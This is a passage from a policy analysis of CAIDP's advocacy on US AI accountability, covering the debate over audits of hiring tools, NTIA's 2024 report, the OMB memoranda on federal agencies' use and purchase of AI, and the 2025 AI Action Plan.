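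Even compulsory audits would not catch everything. An auditor who compared a tool's results only for men and women could miss that it also rejected disabled applicants. CAIDP's six points also leave open who would choose and pay the auditor, and a vendor may prefer a lenient one.

### The case for voluntary measures

The HR Policy Association, which represents personnel chiefs at large companies, opposed compulsory outside audits for this kind of software. According to Goodman's summary, the association argued that AI lacked mature, accepted standards for judging bias, and that audits might be burdensome, infringe intellectual property and deepen mistrust of the tools.

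Other business groups objected to compulsory audits more generally. The Business Roundtable wanted the government to encourage companies to assess themselves, and the Developers Alliance wanted companies to judge their own level of risk. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Engine, which speaks for start-ups, warned that compulsory licences would build a "regulatory moat" around large companies that could afford them. After NTIA's report came out, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that policy should encourage businesses to hire more engineers, not "more auditors and lawyers". In the same statement, ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Omaar described voluntary frameworks as more adaptable and more effective when the technology changes quickly.

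The lack of standards was the best of these objections. Even PwC, which sells audits and would gain from a requirement, told NTIA that the word "audit" means little without accepted standards. International standards usually take about three years to write. But this is a weaker reason to delay an audit requirement for hiring tools, where discrimination law already supplies a benchmark, than in areas where nobody agrees on what to measure. Cost is a good reason to exempt small firms and low-risk systems, but a weaker one to exempt a tool that screens thousands of people.

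CAIDP's phrase "no meaningful impact" goes too far, because voluntary schemes can work. Goodman cites Energy Star, a US government label for efficient appliances that manufacturers can choose to seek. By the programme's own estimate, a typical household that buys labelled products saves about $450 a year on energy. Those buyers get the savings themselves. When an employer buys a hiring tool, however, the rejected applicant is the one harmed by its mistakes, so market pressure is likely to be much weaker.

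Many commenters wanted something in between. SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, thought audits should focus on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. BSA, a software trade group, supported mandatory impact assessments but not compulsory outside audits. It also argued that companies would look less hard for problems if they had to publish the results. This is a difficulty for CAIDP, because people need information to contest a decision, and companies may record that information less candidly if outsiders will read it. One way around this is to give regulators the full assessment and publish a shorter account.

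AI developers were also divided. Anthropic recommended mandatory pre-release adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. OpenAI favoured voluntary commitments on testing but supported licences for the most capable future models.

EPIC, the privacy group that Rotenberg co-founded, joined Accountable Tech and the AI Now Institute in warning that rules built mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones. The three groups wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful. CAIDP's insistence on legal standards addresses part of this criticism, but its plan would still rely on auditors to find violations.

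### NTIA's report compared with CAIDP's points

NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024, with eight recommendations. NTIA head Alan Davidson told reporters that it called for more transparency, independent evaluations and "consequences for imposing new risks", according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). The report was closer to CAIDP's position than to the business groups', but it limited mandatory evaluation to high-risk systems.

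| CAIDP's point | NTIA's position |
|---|---|
| No release of unsafe products | Partly accepted: some systems need independent evaluation before release, but certifying every system would be impractical |
| Protection of rights, democracy and the rule of law | Largely accepted on rights: systems that threaten rights or safety should get extra scrutiny |
| Use of international texts | Partly accepted: NTIA quoted the OECD principles but took its definition of trustworthy AI from NIST |
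| Mandatory assessments, audits and certification | Accepted for high-risk systems where needed, both before release and afterwards |
| Legal standards and remedies | Accepted in principle, but NTIA left most questions of liability to courts, agencies and legislatures |
| An international treaty | Not among the eight recommendations, which instead support international technical standards |

Goodman writes in the report that non-binding technical standards are not enough, and that separate legal or regulatory requirements are needed "to set norms and compel adherence". A footnote to that sentence quotes CAIDP's criticism of the NIST framework. The citation shows that NTIA read the comment and found it useful, but not that CAIDP changed the result, since the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, and several other commenters also argued that voluntary measures were insufficient.

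NTIA recommended that federal agencies "require as needed" independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems. It noted that some agencies already had the power to do this and others might need new authority. Because there were too few qualified auditors, it also wanted the government to train more evaluators and give them access to data and computing power. CAIDP did not mention this shortage in its six points, but a legal duty to hire an auditor would achieve little if competent ones were unavailable.

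None of this bound anyone. An agency could decline to use its powers, and Congress could decline to grant new ones.

### The complaint about OpenAI

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate the company and halt further commercial releases of its GPT models. It also asked for independent assessments before any new release and throughout each model's life. It made a similar request to NTIA in June.

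The FTC can act without a new AI law because it already has power over unfair or deceptive business practices. It has sometimes made companies destroy algorithms they developed with unlawfully obtained data, as Goodman notes. But no statute required OpenAI to commission an audit before release, so CAIDP had to argue that releasing the model was itself unfair or deceptive. The FTC opened an investigation that summer and had not finished it when CAIDP wrote to senators in November 2024.

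### Voluntary commitments from AI companies

Goodman records that in July 2023 the Biden administration secured voluntary commitments from leading AI developers to test their models and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Eight more companies made commitments that September. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary commitment to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

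The promise to hire auditors partly meets CAIDP's demand for audits, but not its demand for legal standards and remedies. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deceptive, but that is less certain than a penalty written into law. The 2026 commitment also covers only those six companies. The vendor in the hiring example could still sell its software without an outside audit, except where a state or city required one.

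## The demand for binding rules on the government's own use of AI

Federal agencies use AI in areas such as law enforcement, health care and access to benefits. Since October 2021 CAIDP has asked OMB to regulate that use. CAIDP could support this demand by pointing to a legal duty to act, which it couldn't do when it asked for an AI Bill of Rights or compulsory audits.

### What the 2020 order and statute required

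CAIDP relied on President Trump's Executive Order 13960, signed on December 3, 2020, and the AI in Government Act, which became law on December 27 that year. CAIDP told NAIAC in March 2023 that both required OMB to seek public comment "regarding establishment of regulations" for agencies' use of AI.

Neither text requires anyone to write regulations. Trump's order, as printed in the Federal Register, set nine principles for civilian agencies. For example, their AI had to be lawful, accurate, understandable and regularly monitored. The order gave OMB 180 days, until June 1, 2021, to post a "roadmap" of its planned guidance, with a schedule for public engagement "where appropriate". It did not cover defence or national-security systems, and it gave nobody a right to sue.

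Congress's *AI in Government Act of 2020* required OMB to publish a draft memorandum for public comment within 180 days, by June 25, 2021, and send the final version to agency heads within 270 days, by September 23. The memorandum had to inform agencies' policies on buying and using AI, recommend ways to remove barriers, and identify best practices against discrimination. Each agency then had 180 days to post a plan for following the memorandum, or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB also had to update the memorandum every two years for a decade.

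CAIDP was right that the Act required public comment, but wrong that it required regulations. This matters because a new administration can replace a memorandum much more easily than a regulation. Even a regulation might have been less secure than CAIDP hoped, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts matters of agency management from its rulemaking requirements.

### CAIDP's letters to OMB

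OMB missed both deadlines in the Act, issuing neither a draft nor a memorandum. On October 19, 2021, less than four weeks after the second deadline, CAIDP wrote to OMB about the need for regulations. It warned that delay "places at risk fundamental rights, public safety, and commitments" that the United States had made on trustworthy AI.

OMB still published nothing. In December 2022 Congress essentially repeated its instruction in another statute, the Advancing American AI Act. In March 2023 CAIDP asked NAIAC to press for what it called "this very delayed rulemaking", and on April 24 it wrote to OMB again, in a letter it lists as "CAIDP Renews Call to OMB to Initiate AI Rulemaking".

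The complaint about delay was justified. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, also found that OMB had not yet developed the required guidance on acquiring and using AI.

### Executive Order 14110 and OMB's memorandum

President Biden's order of October 30, 2023, gave OMB 150 days to issue the guidance, which had to include minimum practices for managing risk wherever the government's use of AI affected people's rights or safety. OMB then had another 180 days to bring contracts into line with it. OMB published a draft on November 1 and the final memorandum, M-24-10, on March 28, 2024, the 150th day.

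OMB had missed the Act's deadline by two and a half years, but it met the President's deadline on the exact day. His order probably mattered much more than CAIDP's letters. But a draft appeared two days after the order, so work on it must have begun earlier, and the letters may have added some pressure.

CAIDP's list of statements has no filing on the order itself. In a 2025 guide for commenters, CAIDP said that both the Trump and Biden administrations had issued "important" orders on AI, and it listed Biden's as recommended reading.

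*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) traces many of M-24-10's safeguards to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. If this is right, the Blueprint influenced agencies, through OMB, more than the few direct mentions in departments' records suggest. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the memorandum, so she knows the history firsthand but is not a neutral judge of it.

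Under M-24-10, an agency first had to decide whether its use of AI affected rights or safety. OMB listed uses it presumed would qualify, such as law enforcement risk assessments and systems that control access to benefits. Simple software could qualify too. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, uses logistic regression, a basic statistical method, to estimate patients' health risks.

If a use qualified, the agency had to:

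- assess its likely impact and test it in realistic conditions before using it;
- monitor its performance afterwards and have people review the risks periodically;
- where it affected rights, consult the groups concerned, notify people it had harmed, and offer human review and, where practicable, a way to opt out.

An agency that could not comply by December 1, 2024, had to stop using the system unless it had an extension or a waiver.

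OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), its reply to comments on the draft, explains why the tests had to depend on context. Software that summarises news articles may do little harm, but the same software could leave a medical detail out of its summary of a veteran's benefits application and cost the veteran a payment. The agency would therefore have to test it on realistic applications and let the veteran have a person reconsider the decision.

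The waivers were a weakness because they let an agency exempt its own systems. Its chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system if following the practice would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. After commenters objected, OMB required the officer to recertify each waiver every year and publish a summary of the reasons.

M-24-10 came close to what CAIDP had asked for, because agencies had to obey it. But OMB declined to commit to penalties, such as withholding budget approval from agencies that broke the rules. One commenter doubted that OMB could order agencies to stop using AI. In response, OMB cited the two AI statutes and its older authority over government information technology.

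### The consultation on the draft

OMB received 208 written submissions on the draft between November 2 and December 5, 2023. It is unclear whether CAIDP, which had spent two years demanding this consultation, sent one. CAIDP's own list shows none, but the list also omits its October 2021 letter to OMB, which CAIDP cites elsewhere. OMB's reply does not name commenters. A few of them asked OMB to incorporate the OECD AI Principles, as CAIDP regularly does, but other groups could have made the same request.

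Other advocacy groups wanted a stricter memorandum. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2023) praised the draft but asked for more transparency and more detailed guidance on waivers, public lists of AI uses, and tests for discrimination. EPIC, in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2023), also asked OMB to strengthen the draft, including the rules on which systems counted as affecting rights or safety. The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, wanted OMB to remove the blanket exemptions for intelligence agencies and national-security systems.

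OMB kept those exemptions because Biden's order required it to leave national-security systems to a separate memorandum. Some commenters feared that agencies would apply them to police or immigration software with only a minor security purpose. OMB replied that federal law limits what counts as a national-security system. This only partly addresses the concern, because the agency that wants to use the software also decides whether it qualifies.

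Commenters also asked OMB to ban some uses, including predictive policing and emotion recognition. OMB refused, but told agencies not to use AI when the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks. It also added the use of biometrics to identify suspects, missing people and victims to its list of uses presumed to affect rights.

Stanford's RegLab, a research group that works with government agencies, warned that formal notice and comment can take years and slow the adoption of useful AI. OMB finalized its memorandum less than five months after the draft, which suggests that consultation on a single memorandum need not take that long. But a formal rule usually takes longer, and the delays would multiply if agencies had to go through the process for each tool. OMB required agencies to consult affected groups, but rejected a proposal that they publish source code and training data and seek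 public comment on their AI documentation. This was a reasonable compromise for most software, though it left outsiders dependent on what agencies chose to disclose.

### Rules for buying AI

Agencies buy much of their AI from companies and may be unable to test it properly unless the contract gives them access to the necessary information. The day after issuing M-24-10, OMB published a *Request for Information* (2024) asking how contracts could support the new rules. CAIDP sent comments on April 29, 2024, the last day for submissions. CAIDP's list gives only the title of these comments, which repeats the subject of OMB's request. CAIDP stated its position most clearly a year later, when it asked the Trump administration to keep the resulting memorandum and "ensure accountability, managing risk and assessing performance".

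Six other organisations filed a joint response on the same day, EPIC and the Brennan Center's *Comments Regarding the Office of Management and Budget's Request for Information* (2024), pressing for more transparency from vendors and for contracts that could adapt to new risks. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the think tank ITIF, took a lighter approach, recommending voluntary standard contract terms in ITIF's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024). It expected these terms to make buying more efficient and attract a wider range of vendors.

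OMB issued its procurement memorandum, M-24-18, on September 24, 2024, again on the last day Biden's order allowed. The memorandum went further than voluntary terms by requiring agencies to make sure that the AI they bought complied with M-24-10 if they used it in ways that affected rights or safety. CAIDP's request to keep the memorandum suggests that the group was broadly satisfied with it, but does not show that CAIDP's comments shaped the text.

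### The replacement memoranda of April 2025

Three days after revoking Biden's order in January 2025, Trump ordered a review of the policies based on it. A coalition that included EPIC urged OMB to keep the minimum practices and the public lists of AI uses. It argued that both rested on existing statutes and followed the principles in Trump's 2020 order.

OMB replaced both memoranda on April 3. The White House (2025) presented the change as part of removing barriers to American leadership in AI, but much of the earlier system remained. The comparison below of M-24-10 and its replacement, M-25-21, draws on Friedler and Selbst.

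| | M-24-10 (Biden) | M-25-21 (Trump) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses under stricter rules | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact", a single category with largely the same coverage |
| Uses presumed to qualify | Included election integrity and many uses in education | Dropped those, but kept many others, including access to benefits |
| Bias and equity | A central concern | A lower priority, with some civil-rights protections left |
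| Agencies that cannot comply | Must stop using the system | Must stop using the system |

The procurement memorandum changed even less. Its replacement, M-25-22, still requires contracts to ensure compliance with the minimum practices for high-impact uses. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, it also adds a ban on vendors using non-public government data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

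Friedler and Selbst explain the continuity by arguing that a government needs documents like these to function. The AI in Government Act probably helped too, because OMB could not lawfully leave agencies without an AI memorandum. But the Act sets only broad aims, and it requires OMB to seek public comment only on the first draft, not on updates. OMB could therefore weaken the protections against bias without asking the public.

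### CAIDP's recommendations for the AI Action Plan

While OMB was rewriting the memoranda, OSTP was collecting ideas for a national AI Action Plan. CAIDP filed comments on March 15, 2025. *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* makes ten recommendations, several of them borrowed from Trump's 2020 order. For example, CAIDP asked the government to "ensure that human roles and responsibilities are clearly defined, and appropriately assigned", almost exactly what Trump had told agencies to do.

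CAIDP sensibly used language President Trump had already approved, but with small changes it asked for considerably more than he had. Trump had required agencies to make AI understandable "as appropriate" and traceable "to the extent practicable", and CAIDP left out both qualifiers. Trump's principles covered only civilian agencies, while CAIDP also wanted to keep dangerous or rights-violating systems out of the private sector.

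The White House published America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025.

| CAIDP's request | Trump's 2020 order | The 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Develop AI that needs less energy and data | No equivalent | Faster construction of data centres and power supplies |
| Ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention | No equivalent | No call to ratify; criticism of burdensome international rules |
| Fully fund the AI Safety Institute and lead on safety standards | General principle of safety and security | Testing work for the renamed institute, but no promise of full funding |
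| Keep OMB's procurement memorandum | Principles apply to purchases | New demand that language models bought by agencies be free of "ideological bias" |
| Define human roles and responsibilities | Almost identical wording | No equivalent |
| Keep dangerous AI out of government and the private sector | Safety principle for agencies only | Tests for national-security risks, but no power to block a release |
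| Keep out AI that violates privacy, civil liberties or civil rights | Similar principle for agencies only | Emphasis on free speech |
| Make AI understandable to experts and users | Almost identical wording, with a qualifier | Research into how AI systems work |
| Document systems and make them traceable | Similar wording, with qualifiers | No equivalent |
| Promote transparency in content moderation and in AI that affects people's lives | Transparency principle for agencies only | Removal of references to misinformation and diversity from NIST's framework |

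In June, the Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute, a NIST body that tested advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the function CAIDP wanted to protect survived. CAIDP had also largely got what it wanted on procurement in April, when OMB kept most of the earlier rules. It had less success with the plan itself, which overlaps with CAIDP's recommendations mostly on testing and research. Many others who commented to OSTP wanted the same things.

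### The June 2025 House hearing

CAIDP returned to the subject on June 5, 2025, with a statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform for a hearing on the federal government's use of AI. The printed index of documents in the committee's *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes statements from two security companies, Cyera and Flashpoint, but not CAIDP's.

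Nancy Mace, who chaired the hearing, welcomed the revocation of Biden's order and complained that slow purchasing kept good AI out of agencies. But she also praised the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, a bill that senior committee members from both parties introduced in the previous Congress. Such a statute would be a more durable route to what CAIDP wants than an OMB memorandum, because a president could not undo it as easily.

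Stephen Lynch, speaking for the Democrats, was more concerned that agencies were ignoring the safeguards they already had. He cited reports that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, had fed sensitive personal data into unvetted AI software, and that Musk's chatbot, Grok, was running on Homeland Security systems without approval. Lynch moved to subpoena Musk, and the hearing stalled in a dispute over the vote. If the reports were accurate, the immediate problem was a lack of enforcement, and a stricter memorandum would not necessarily fix that.

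CAIDP's list shows no later filing to a federal body on the government's use of AI.

### The rules in late 2026

OMB memos M-25-21 and M-25-22 remain the main rules for civilian agencies. Trump's 2020 order also remains in effect, and GAO still counts it among the federal requirements on AI. But in January 2026 GAO found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that experts had identified.

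Newer rules deal mainly with purchases. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and in December OMB told agencies how to apply them. The Pentagon issued its own guidance for contracting officials in October 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These rules also use the government's buying power to impose conditions on AI companies, as CAIDP proposed in 2022, but for a different purpose.

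The General Services Administration drafted a standard AI clause for contracts and asked for comments. CDT, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, a digital-rights group), Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026) responded jointly in April. According to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026), the final language included changes that industry groups had requested and was due to take effect on October 19.

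Agencies still have considerable influence over which systems face the stricter rules. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact AI, the category that needs extra scrutiny, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). An agency that follows this advice could use such software without the impact assessment that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, although federal discrimination law would still apply.
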